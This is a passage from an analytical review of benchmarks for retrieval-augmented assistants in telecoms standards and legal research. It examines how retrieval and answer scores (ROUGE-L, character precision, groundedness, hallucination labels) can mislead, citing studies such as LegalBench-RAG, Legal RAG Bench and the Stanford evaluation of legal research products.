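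The assistant also replied that there was no answer to a third question, about the optional output of a location service. This time faithfulness was 0, and the experts thought the judge's verdicts were wrong. Two similar refusals therefore received the highest and lowest possible scores. Developers would be safer counting refusals separately and checking whether the retrieved passage lacked the answer.

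### The Radio Regulations test

The Ericsson researchers could tell exactly when retrieval had failed, because each question had one gold section and the retriever returned one section. This is harder to check when an assistant retrieves several passages that don't line up with the gold text. El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025) devised a retrieval score for this situation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*. The Radio Regulations are the binding international rules for using radio frequencies, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

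Their score joins the retrieved passages together and compares the result with the gold text using ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has L words, the retrieved text has R and the gold text has C, then

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (R + C)

A long retrieved text can't score close to 1, even if it contains the whole gold text. For example, if the gold text has 1,000 words and the retrieved text has 3,000, the maximum is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. El Kassimi and colleagues therefore count retrieval as correct if it reaches 70% of the maximum. Here that is 0.35, which requires the retrieved text to contain 700 of the 1,000 gold words in the right order.

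The best setting retrieved seven passages of 700 words each and scored 97%. El Kassimi and colleagues conclude that passages have to be long enough to capture the rules. But the results follow the total amount of retrieved text almost exactly:

| Passages retrieved | Total words | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 300 words | 900 | 0% |
| 7 of 150 words | 1,050 | 1% |
| 5 of 300 words | 1,500 | 73% |
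| 7 of 300 words | 2,100 | 91% |
| 3 of 700 words | 2,100 | 92% |
| 7 of 500 words | 3,500 | 95% |
| 5 of 700 words | 3,500 | 95% |
| 7 of 700 words | 4,900 | 97% |

The formula probably explains much of this pattern. When the retrieved text is shorter than the gold text, 70% of the retrieved words have to match, so one right passage among three may not be enough. When the retrieved text is much longer, many words of the gold text will appear in it in order by chance, especially in regulations that repeat the same legal phrases. The retriever may therefore have found the rule more often than the 0% suggests and less often than the 97% suggests.

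Answer accuracy supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, answered 57% of the questions correctly with three 400-word passages and 59% with five 1,000-word passages. Accuracy barely changed with more than four times as much text, although the retrieval score rises steeply over that range.

Retrieval helped. Without it, the same model answered only 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly on its own, 59.6% with the full documents attached and 70.9% with retrieved passages. The questions were all multiple choice, so the test did not cover written explanations or citations.

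Some of the questions are also poor. A language model wrote the questions, another filtered them, and people removed only the obviously illogical ones. El Kassimi and colleagues acknowledge that experts had not formally checked the set. One question is about which frequency band a resolution identifies for high-altitude platforms, which carry radio equipment in the stratosphere. GPT-4o chose 25.25–27.5 GHz without retrieval, which was marked wrong, and 27.0–27.5 GHz with retrieval, which was marked right. But according to GPT-4o's summary of the retrieved text, the resolution identifies 25.25–27.0 GHz for signals going up to the platform and 27.0–27.5 GHz for signals coming down. Together these make up the whole band in the first answer, so an engineer would probably have marked that answer right and the second one wrong.

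### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple choice is common in telecoms tests because a program can grade the answers cheaply and consistently. ORAN-Bench-13K has about 13,000 such questions on O-RAN, a set of specifications for building mobile networks from separate, open components. According to *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026), one language model wrote each question from a passage and another answered it from the same passage. If their answers matched, the question stayed in the set.

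This procedure checks that the passage contains the answer, but the question may make no sense without the passage. *TeleResilienceBench* (2026) includes a question about which standard "the provided context" mentions, although the test provides no context. The tested model detected the problem but still had to pick an option.

*Benchmarking Vector, Graph and Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Pipelines* (Ahmad, Nezami and colleagues, 2025) compares three retrievers on 600 of these questions, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the generator. One retriever uses vectors, one uses a graph (a stored network of terms and the relationships between them), and the third combines the two. The researchers calculated Ragas scores and the share of correct choices. They call that share "factual correctness", but it is not the Ragas score of that name.

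| Score | Vector | Graph | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Context relevance | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Answer relevance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The combined retriever produced the most correct choices but had the lowest context relevance and answer relevance. A developer choosing by either score would have picked the graph retriever and lost eight percentage points of accuracy. This fits the Ericsson researchers' advice to avoid both scores. Faithfulness was a slightly better guide, since the combined and graph retrievers were level on it. However, the differences are small, and no engineer checked the explanations.

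A correct choice doesn't prove that the retriever found the answer either. In one question, the assistant had to identify which component notifies another about an improved configuration. With the combined retriever, it chose the right option but said that the text didn't describe the notification. It inferred the answer from the component's general role and ruled out the other options. An engineer reading a written answer would want to know that this was a guess.

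The best-known telecoms tests come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association. When it launched its open benchmarks in 2025, the GSMA reported that GPT-4 scored below 75% on TeleQnA, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions on telecoms, and below 40% on sorting 3GPP documents by subject. In October, it published a second version with five parts (GSMA, 2025). The table gives the results for GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

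| Part | Task | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | Multiple choice on telecoms knowledge | 82.5 |
| TeleLogs | Choosing the cause of a network fault | 80.0 |
| TeleMath | Calculations with a numerical answer | 70.3 |
| 3GPP-TSG | Matching 3GPP text to its working group | 67.9 |
| TeleYAML | Writing network configuration files | 27.1 |

A program grades the first four by exact match, and an automated judge compares each configuration file with a reference solution. None of the five requires the model to retrieve or cite a passage. A high score on TeleQnA may therefore help an operator choose a model to generate answers, but it doesn't show whether an assistant built on that model will find the right clause.

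Naresh Chouhan of the GSMA warned in September that the leading models still do not perform well in telecoms settings (Pearce, 2026, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*). In November, the GSMA and the ITU signed a letter of intent to work together on open AI for telecoms, but it is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*).

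### Finding one clause among thousands

Other researchers test the retriever without asking for an answer. *TeleEmbedBench* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) compares eight embedding models on O-RAN specifications, 3GPP's Release 19 and the code of srsRAN, an open-source 5G system. One language model wrote a question from each chosen passage and another checked it, producing 9,000 questions. A retriever gets credit only if it ranks the passage the question was written from first.

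The best embedding model did this for 62.5% of the O-RAN questions and 61.9% of the 3GPP questions. Most of the eight models stayed below 50%. The 3GPP figure comes from searching about 42,000 passages, which is much harder than searching Ericsson's 14 documents.

Gajjar and Shah show why neighboring clauses are easy to confuse. Two test procedures in one specification have identical fifth, sixth and seventh steps. In both, the eighth step is a message from the core network, but one message is a request for the base station to set up a connection and the other accepts the phone's registration. If an engineer asks about the eighth step and the retriever returns the wrong procedure, the answer will probably name the wrong message.

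The figure of about 62% probably understates how often the retriever found something useful. Standards repeat information, so a passage that counts as wrong may still contain the answer. About 18% of the questions break off mid-sentence, which Gajjar and Shah kept to represent careless users. Without these questions, the best results rose to about 66%. The researchers tested only embedding models with fewer than a billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

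The 3GPP collection contains only Release 19, so the test can't show whether a retriever confuses it with an earlier release. The collection also leaves out tables and figures, where standards give many of their values. TeleTables, a separate benchmark cited in *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), tests whether models can interpret telecoms tables.

Gajjar and Shah also checked whether better retrieval led to better answers. They had two sizes of Gemma 3 answer O-RAN multiple-choice questions using passages retrieved by the best and the worst embedding models. The best embedding model led to more correct answers at every number of passages they tried. This is evidence that the retrieval test measures something important, although comparing the best model with the worst makes a difference easier to find.

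*MM-Telco* (2025) includes a similar retrieval test, with 10,000 3GPP documents to search and 1,000 questions written by GPT-4o. Some of the documents have no questions about them and serve only as distractions. A separate task in the benchmark has long-answer questions from 3GPP documents.

### Written answers

Written answers can reveal differences that multiple-choice questions miss. Developers at Amazon Web Services and Bouygues Telecom tested *TelcoAI*, the system that searches 3GPP documents by release, on 100 multiple-choice questions and on 41 questions from experts that needed written answers. About 60% of the expert questions could be answered from one document, 25% required several, and 15% required comparing versions. All the results below used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, now an old model, to generate the answers.

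| System | Multiple choice, correct | Written answers, recall |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67% | 42% |
| Basic retrieval | 82% | 63% |
| Telco-RAG | 91% | 72% |
| Chat3GPP | 92% | 75% |
| TelcoAI | 93% | 87% |

Recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the written answer contains. The three specialized systems score almost the same on multiple choice, at 91% to 93%, but their recall on written answers differs by as much as 15 percentage points. An engineer who saw only the multiple-choice results would have little reason to prefer any of them. However, there were only 41 written questions, so one or two answers can change the average noticeably, and only about six questions compared versions.

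The text that TelcoAI retrieved contained 83% of the reference claims (claim recall), while its answers contained 87% (recall). Some facts must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as the model's training or the diagrams that the system also passes to it. Faithfulness was 92%. RAGChecker produced all these scores with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and no expert graded the answers. The developers chose recall as the main measure so that extra detail would not count against the assistant.

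Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSec-RAN*, went further and listed the points that each answer had to mention. Their system gives security advice on O-RAN networks, using a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. It retrieves passages only for questions about what the specifications require, which were 59 of the 313 in the test. An automated judge gives each answer separate scores for faithfulness, correctness and actionability (whether an analyst could use it directly). The overall score is

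overall = 0.3 × faithfulness + 0.5 × correctness + 0.2 × actionability

An answer passes if it scores at least 0.70. The judge also reports coverage, the share of required points that the answer mentions. Coverage doesn't count towards the overall score because the lists of required points vary so much in length and detail.

One question was about how an operator could detect a particular attack. The answer described a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts traffic between two parties, but the attack was spoofing, in which someone sends traffic under a false identity. The answer scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.7 for correctness, 0.6 for actionability and only 0.33 for coverage. Its overall score was 0.77, so it passed. A minimum coverage score would have stopped it, and so would a rule that any answer naming the wrong attack fails. Mishra and colleagues leave comparing the judge's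 scores with expert opinion to future work.

The table sets out what each test examines.

| Test | Type of answer | Check on the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Roychowdhury and colleagues (TeleQuAD) | Short written answer | Gold passage and faithfulness |
| El Kassimi and colleagues | Multiple choice | Word overlap with the gold text |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Multiple choice with explanation | Faithfulness and context relevance |
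| GSMA | Multiple choice, labels, numbers and configuration files | None |
| Gajjar and Shah | None in the main test | Gold passage ranked first |
| *MM-Telco* | Includes long answers | Gold document, in a separate task |
| *TelcoAI* (expert questions) | Written answer | Claim recall and faithfulness |
| Mishra and colleagues | Long written answer | No separate retrieval score |

Only the Ericsson researchers compared general-purpose scores with experts' verdicts on the same answers. None of the scores described here checks whether the clause an answer cites supports the claim beside it. TelcoAI instructs its generator to name the specification and section, but RAGChecker compares each claim with the retrieved passages, so a claim can pass even if the answer attributes it to the wrong section.

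Mishra and colleagues' lists of required points include the names of specifications, but an answer only has to mention a name to earn credit for it. In one case, the assistant recommended protecting the link between two parts of a base station with TLS, the encryption used for websites. That link uses other methods, and the answer also left out the most direct remedy, checking the direction recorded in each data packet. But it named both expected security documents, and it received 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.81 overall.

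## Do legal retrieval tests check that the right passage was found?

Most telecoms tests grade the answer and reveal little about the passage it came from. Legal researchers can test retrieval more closely because earlier projects had lawyers mark the important clauses in hundreds of contracts. One such project took more than 40 lawyers a year, and Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) estimate in *LegalBench-RAG* that repeating it would cost about $2 million.

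Pipitone and Houir Alami's test reuses four collections of marked documents: nondisclosure agreements, commercial contracts, merger agreements and the privacy policies of consumer apps. It has 6,858 questions on 714 documents, which total over 79 million characters. An older test, LegalBench, gives the model a clause and a question about it. Pipitone and Houir Alami removed the clause, so the retriever has to find it. They searched the original documents for each marked clause and recorded the positions of its first and last characters. For example, one question is whether a promotion agreement between Exact Sciences and Pfizer includes a right of first refusal, first offer or first negotiation. The correct passage runs from character 51,520 to character 52,804 of that agreement.

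Each question names the one document it needs, so the retriever has to find that contract and then the right clause in it. Each question also started from a clause that a lawyer had marked, so there is always a correct clause to find. The test therefore can't show whether an assistant would notice that a clause is missing, which is often what a lawyer reviewing a contract needs to know.

### Scoring by the character

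With exact positions for the gold clause, Pipitone and Houir Alami could calculate precision and recall from characters instead of whole passages:

character recall = gold characters retrieved / all gold characters

character precision = gold characters retrieved / all characters retrieved

Suppose the gold clause has 200 characters and the retriever returns one passage of 1,000 characters that contains all of it. Recall is 200/200, or 1, and precision is 200/1,000, or 0.2. A document-level score depends only on whether the passage came from the right contract, so this result counts as a success. The table shows other passages the retriever might have returned.

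| Retrieved passage | Recall | Precision | Document-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters, with the whole clause | 1.0 | 0.2 | success |
| 250 characters, with the whole clause | 1.0 | 0.8 | success |
| 1,000 characters, ending halfway through the clause | 0.5 | 0.1 | success |
| 1,000 characters from elsewhere in the same contract | 0 | 0 | success |
| The same clause in another company's contract | 0 | 0 | failure |

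The third passage could badly mislead a reader if the missing half contains an exception. The fourth is useless, yet it gets the same document-level score as the first.

The last two errors both occurred in an experiment by Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*. They used the LegalBench-RAG questions to measure how many retrieved passages came from the wrong document. For nondisclosure agreements, an ordinary system took more than 95% of its passages from the wrong agreement. These agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates, and a passage cut from the middle of one usually contains "the Recipient" instead of the company's name.

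To retrieve fewer passages from the wrong document, Reuter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarize each document in about 150 characters, then added the summary to every passage before computing its embedding. This roughly halved the share of passages from the wrong document. Two legal experts helped them develop a prompt for more precise summaries, but these worked no better than the generic ones.

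One example is a question about whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity lets the recipient independently develop similar information. Without summaries, the top result was the heading of another company's agreement. With the generic summary, the top result was the right clause. Its precision was 97%, but its recall was 50% because the gold text also included a second snippet. With the expert-guided summary, the top result was the opening boilerplate of the Evelozcity agreement, which was the right document but the wrong passage to answer the question.

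Character precision is low for almost every system, partly because the retrieved text is much longer than the relevant clause. If a system retrieves eight passages of 500 characters each, precision for a 200-character clause can't exceed 0.05, even if the clause is in the first passage. Precision is still useful because it indicates how much text a lawyer has to read to check the answer.

### The chunking and reranking results of 2024

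Pipitone and Houir Alami ran their experiments on LegalBench-RAG-mini, a smaller set of 776 questions and 72 documents. They compared passages of exactly 500 characters with passages from a recursive splitter, which keeps paragraphs, sentences and words together where possible. They also tried reordering the retrieved passages with a second model, a general-purpose reranker from Cohere. The table gives their results averaged over the four collections.

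| Method | Recall, 8 passages | Recall, 64 passages | Precision, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 31.9% | 63.5% | 5.3% |
| Recursive splitter | 26.3% | 62.2% | 4.4% |
| Recursive splitter and reranker | 24.3% | 61.1% | 5.0% |

Pipitone and Houir Alami concluded that the recursive splitter without the reranker worked best, but in their own figures fixed-length passages did better on all three measures. Their overall row for fixed-length passages is not the average of the four collections, and it puts recall at 64 passages even higher, at 76.4%. Their results for fixed-length passages with the reranker match those for the recursive splitter without it almost digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.

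The reranker lowered recall slightly and raised precision, so the evidence that it hurts legal retrieval is weak. A later paper, *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026), overstates the drop in recall, reporting that the reranker cut it from 61.06% to 47.54% at 64 passages. Both figures come from the system with the reranker, the first at 64 passages and the second at 32. At 64 passages, recall actually fell from 62.22% without the reranker to 61.06% with it.

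Merger agreements were by far the hardest collection. With fixed-length passages, recall at 64 passages was 26% for merger agreements and 87% for nondisclosure agreements. Pipitone and Houir Alami blame the technical language, but length probably matters too. In the smaller set, merger agreements average about 395,000 characters and nondisclosure agreements about 10,000, so 64 passages of 500 characters could contain three whole nondisclosure agreements.

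The length of the retrieved text also complicates comparisons between systems. Singh and colleagues' system splits documents at section boundaries and labels each passage with its place in the document. On the same 776 questions, it reached a recall of 48.2% with eight passages, against 23.6% for their best baseline, a gain they attribute to the better boundaries. Its precision was lower, at 2.1% against 3.9%. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how much text each system retrieved. By that estimate, the new system retrieved about 23 times the length of the gold clause, and the baseline about 6 times. When the baseline returned 32 passages instead of eight, its recall was 43.6% and its precision 1.9%. With roughly equal amounts of text, the new system's advantage in recall shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 5.

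Singh and colleagues argue that a complete provision is more useful to a language model than a fragment without its conditions. The halved clause in the example above shows why this is plausible. But they didn't test any answers, so they can't say whether the extra text helped.

### What counts as finding a passage

Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, report a recall of 99.1% with 15 passages on the same smaller set, where Singh and colleagues' system had a recall of 57.0% with 16. Part of the difference may come from the search method, since the newer system can search several times and checks each statement against its evidence. But the scoring rules also differ, so the two percentages measure different things. Gaikwad and colleagues count a passage as a hit if it shares even one character, other than a space, with the gold clause. A passage that ended with the first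 letter of a 200-character clause would count as a full hit under their rule but would have a character recall of 0.005, though most overlaps are surely longer.

The 99.1% also depends on questions that name their document. Gaikwad and colleagues wrote a harder test of 360 questions about bills, laws and city policies. A third of the questions require the system to find the relevant bills itself. Recall on this test was 83.0%. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that some of the drop is unavoidable, because a system that returns 15 passages can't find all the gold passages when a question has more than 15. These questions average about 15 gold passages, while the earlier ones average fewer than two.

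### Legal RAG Bench

None of these experiments checked whether a better passage led to a better answer. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, March 2026) tested retrieval and answers together. It uses the Criminal Charge Book, a guide to directing juries that the Judicial College of Victoria, in Australia, publishes for judges. Butler and Butler divided the book into 4,876 passages, picked passages at random and had legal experts write 100 questions, each meant to require one particular passage. The questions use different words from the passages wherever possible, so that keyword matching doesn't help. Each question has a full written reference answer.

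Butler and Butler combined three embedding models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and ran all 100 questions through each of the six pairs. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both language models. GPT-5.2 also served as the automated judge, with an accuracy of 99% by the researchers' own internal review. Each answer received three yes-or-no marks:

- **Correctness:** the reference answer follows from the assistant's answer.
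- **Groundedness:** the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not they are relevant.
- **Retrieval accuracy:** the retriever returned the gold passage.

Groundedness is similar to faithfulness, but it applies to the whole answer instead of each claim. The correctness rule is strict about omissions, because an answer that leaves out part of the reference does not imply all of it.

The three marks then determine the type of error.

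| Passages support the answer | Answer correct | Gold passage retrieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Hallucination |
| Yes | No | No | Retrieval error |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning error |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | No error |

Butler and Butler's rules can classify errors that a faithfulness score misses. For example, the outdated HARQ answer from the first section is a retrieval error if the retrieved passages lack the Release 17 clause, and a reasoning error if the generator had both clauses and used the wrong one.

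Butler and Butler count a correct answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it, because a lawyer has to be able to verify a conclusion as well as reach it. Their definition is stricter than RAGChecker's, which doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if the reference answer supports it.

The table shows the results. With 100 questions, each percentage point is one answer.

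| Embedding model | Language model | Correct | Grounded | Gold passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

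Groundedness would be a poor way to choose between these systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were grounded about equally often with Kanon 2 (95%) and Text Embedding 3 Large (96%), but it gave 18 more correct answers with Kanon 2.

### Correct answers without the gold passage

With Text Embedding 3 Large, the retriever found the gold passage for 52 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly, so it answered at least 25 correctly without the gold passage.

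What the model learned about the law in training can explain few of the 25, because only four of the 100 answers lacked support in the retrieved passages. At least 21 answers were therefore correct and supported by passages other than the gold one. Butler and Butler explain that other passages can also be relevant. That seems likely in a guide to criminal law, where related offenses share many rules and a long section may continue into the next passage. Each question was supposed to need one particular passage, but at least a fifth evidently didn't.

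The same explanation is less certain for GPT-5.2 with Gemini Embedding 001. At least 20 of its 100 answers were correct without the gold passage, but 18 of the 100 were ungrounded. If all 18 were among those 20, as few as two may have had support from other passages, and the rest could have come from the model's training. A developer would have to check individual answers to find out.

The 52% retrieval accuracy understates how often the retriever found something useful. Retrieval accuracy still ranked the embedding models sensibly, since the model that found the gold passage far more often also led to many more correct answers.

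*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) has 532 questions about Canadian case law. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from real decisions, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. To check for relevant documents missing from the gold set, legal experts read what the four best systems had retrieved for 30 of the questions and added every relevant document.

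The experts found many relevant cases that the automatic scores had counted as errors. Once these were counted as relevant, a score that gives more weight to relevant documents near the top of the list rose substantially for all four systems. Recall fell for most of them, probably because each system was now missing relevant cases that the others had found. Only one pair of systems switched places on each score, so the automatic scores were a good guide to how the systems ranked but not to how well each one performed.

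### Does retrieval matter more than the language model?

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval is the main influence on how well a legal assistant performs. Switching from Text Embedding 3 Large to Kanon 2 raised correctness by 17.5 percentage points on average. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

However, the comparison depends on which models were tested. The two language models were both leading models of similar ability, so the difference between them was bound to be small. The embedding models differed much more, as one was made for legal text and the other two for general use. The choice of language model would have mattered more if the test had included a much weaker one.

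They also argue that poor retrieval causes many hallucinations, and GPT-5.2's results support this. It gave 3 ungrounded answers with Kanon 2, but 13 and 18 with the other two embedding models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 5, 4 and 8, so the effect was small at most. GPT-5.2's results also show a weakness in the error rules, which count every ungrounded answer as a hallucination even if a better retriever would have prevented it. A developer might therefore replace the language model when the retriever was at fault.

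Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2, and Isaacus paid for the benchmark. They disclose this and have published the data and code, so anyone can repeat the test. But they chose the documents, the questions and the competing models, and they used Kanon's tokenizer to limit passage length. A buyer should look for confirmation from someone else, though none of this shows that the result is wrong.

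Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the University of British Columbia, provide some independent evidence. Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the other embedding models in their test, even though Isaacus had given them free use of it. Its best configuration found 41% of the gold documents in the first ten results, compared with 46% for Google's Gemini Embedding 2. The results aren't directly comparable with Butler and Butler's, whose test used an older Google model and involved finding a passage in a guide rather than whole court decisions. Still, Kanon 2's lead of more than 30 points in that test may not carry over to other legal collections.

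Zhao and colleagues' results agree with Butler and Butler's on the broader point. When Zhao's team gave three language models text from the gold documents, 58% to 63% of the claims in the answers matched the expert's answer, compared with 42% to 49% when the systems retrieved the text themselves. Some of the drop may be unfair to the systems, because an answer based on a different but relevant case can be sound and still not match.

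One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how a retriever can match the words of a question but miss the legal issue. A woman asked what can happen to a former partner who keeps entering her home. Two of the systems retrieved a case in which police entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both the question and the case involve someone entering a home uninvited, but the case concerns the limits on police powers, so it doesn't help her.

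Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored the age of a case and the authority of the court that decided it. A retriever could therefore get full credit for retrieving an overruled decision, such as *Casey* in the US. The next section covers errors of this kind in commercial research products.

### Are the contract questions too easy?

Butler and Butler also criticize LegalBench-RAG, describing most of its questions as low-value and relatively trivial because a yes or no would answer them. They give the question about the Exact Sciences and Pfizer agreement as an example.

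The criticism is fair if someone uses the test as evidence of legal reasoning. Recognizing a right of first refusal in a clause takes little reasoning, and the question often uses the same legal term as the clause. The criticism is less fair to a retrieval test, since LegalBench-RAG scores whether a system locates the clause, not its yes-or-no answer. Lawyers do search long contracts for particular clauses, and the low recall on merger agreements shows that this was difficult for retrievers in 2024. Gaikwad and colleagues' 99.1% result suggests that newer systems nearly always retrieve at least part of the right clause, but it doesn't show that they retrieve all of it.

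### Bar exam and housing questions

Two tests from Stanford use questions that require more reasoning. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bar Exam QA, which has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from past and practice US bar exams, and Housing Statute QA, which has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law. A law student found gold passages for the past exam questions, and the practice exams came with explanations that could serve as gold passages. For the housing questions, the gold passages are statutes that legal researchers had cited in a database of eviction laws.

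A bar exam question describes a short scenario, and the retriever has to find the legal rule that determines the answer among about 857,000 passages. The scenario and the rule may have few words in common. BM25 found 5% of the gold passages within its first ten results, and an embedding model called E5-large-v2 found 7%. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue and suggest possible rules, and adding this text to the search raised E5-large-v2's recall by about nine percentage points.

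The housing results also depend heavily on how success is defined. Many questions have more than one gold statute. E5-large-v2's recall was 50.6% if finding any one of them was enough, and 24.4% if all of them were required. The looser count could hide a serious omission if one statute contains a rule and another its exception. But the stricter count may be too harsh, because Zheng and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question in the database into several yes-or-no questions, and some of the gold statutes may not be relevant to every one.

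The retriever also searched only the statutes of the state in the question, so it could not return a similar law from the wrong state. This made the test easier than real use, in the same way as Ericsson's test on a single 3GPP release.

Guessing would get about a quarter of the bar exam questions and half of the housing questions right. Butler and Butler object that a model can also reach the correct choice from invented facts, which the score would not show. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their format and range of subjects don't represent all the questions lawyers have. They also found that better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. Retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the housing questions by 23.5 percentage points, but the same model struggled to apply even the gold passages to the bar exam questions.

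### Suggestions for judges

All the tests above rely on passages that someone marked in advance. *What the Scores Miss* (2026), a small study of a drafting tool for UK judges, instead compares the retriever's similarity scores with a legal assessment of what it returned. When a judge presses a key, the tool shows sentences from about 4,000 judgments that are similar to the last 100 characters of the draft, but it does not write any text itself. It is meant to help the judge find analogies, which are earlier cases where a court reasoned in a comparable way.

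The developers built four versions, which differ in the information they add to each sentence before computing its embedding. They tested each version on eight texts, with ten suggestions per text, for a total of 320. They wrote the grading rules with an expert in Irish and UK common law. They then graded the suggestions themselves, and the expert corrected the grades.

| Information added to each sentence | Average similarity | Expert's rank |
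|---|---|---|
| Its role, such as facts or reasoning | 0.649 | 3rd |
| Case name, year and judge | 0.669 | 2nd |
| Summary of the whole case | 0.575 | 4th |
| Role, case name, year and judge | 0.654 | 1st |

The version that the expert ranked first had the second-highest average similarity. By itself, this is weak evidence against the similarity score, because the top two averages differ by just 0.015 and the other two versions rank in the same order by score as they do by the expert's judgment. The averages are also not strictly comparable, since adding different text to a sentence changes its embedding even if the sentence is equally useful.

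The individual suggestions are stronger evidence. Those with a similarity of at least 0.85 often repeated the judge's text almost word for word, and many received low grades as analogies. A near-copy has very high similarity but gives the judge nothing new to consider.

Such copies could also mislead a judge. Courts often quote the same passage from a leading case, so a list of ten near-identical sentences may look like the independent views of ten courts. The developers therefore recommend that drafting tools label near-verbatim matches. They have not yet tested whether judges would notice the repetition without a label, but plan to study this with judges and law clerks.

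## How often do legal research products misstate or miscite the law?

The tests in the previous section require access to a system's collection and retriever. Lawyers who subscribe to a commercial research product, and outsiders who want to test it, see only an answer and a list of sources. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three products within that limit, pasting in 202 questions by hand and grading every answer. They had preregistered the questions, or filed them publicly before the test, so they couldn't keep only the ones the products answered badly.

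LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the US. LexisNexis's product, Lexis+ AI, draws on the company's full collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters's two products in the test were Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases, statutes and regulations, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only legal practice guides that the company's lawyers write. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They tested Westlaw in late May and the others between March 22 and April 22. Both companies have since released newer products.

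The table gives the four kinds of question, with a shortened example of each.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
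| Factual recall | 30 | What year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the question set difficult by including many questions on which courts disagreed or the law had recently changed. They say their results don't estimate how often lawyers receive bad answers in daily work. They wanted to know whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the companies' marketing suggested. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

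### What counted as a hallucination

The graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, counting irrelevant replies as refusals. They then gave every correct answer a second mark based on its citations: grounded, misgrounded or ungrounded. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

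The two marks together give the final label.

| Answer | Citations | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

These rules are strict about false statements. A single one makes the whole answer incorrect, even if it has no bearing on the question.

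Magesh and colleagues' grading is lenient about omissions. Graders could mark an answer as partly correct if everything in it was true but it left out something relevant, and Magesh and colleagues then counted these answers as correct. One of their sample questions is whether California police must tell drivers why they have stopped them. A reply that they generally must, with no mention of the state law that requires it, is partly correct. An answer that gives a rule without its exception could also count as correct, provided its wording isn't false. The label "incomplete" is therefore misleading, because it covers refusals and missing citations but not answers that leave out relevant law. In Butler and Butler's benchmark, by contrast, an answer that omits part of the reference fails.

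Three people graded the answers, using their knowledge of the law. A fourth regraded 48 of the answers from the written rules alone and gave the same final label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77. This is good agreement for such a difficult task, but the final labels still differed for about one in seven of the regraded answers.

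### Two meanings of "grounded"

In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows from the documents the model received, even if those documents are wrong or irrelevant. Faithfulness and the groundedness mark in Butler and Butler's benchmark both measure this. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, in which an answer is grounded if it rests on authority that governs the question.

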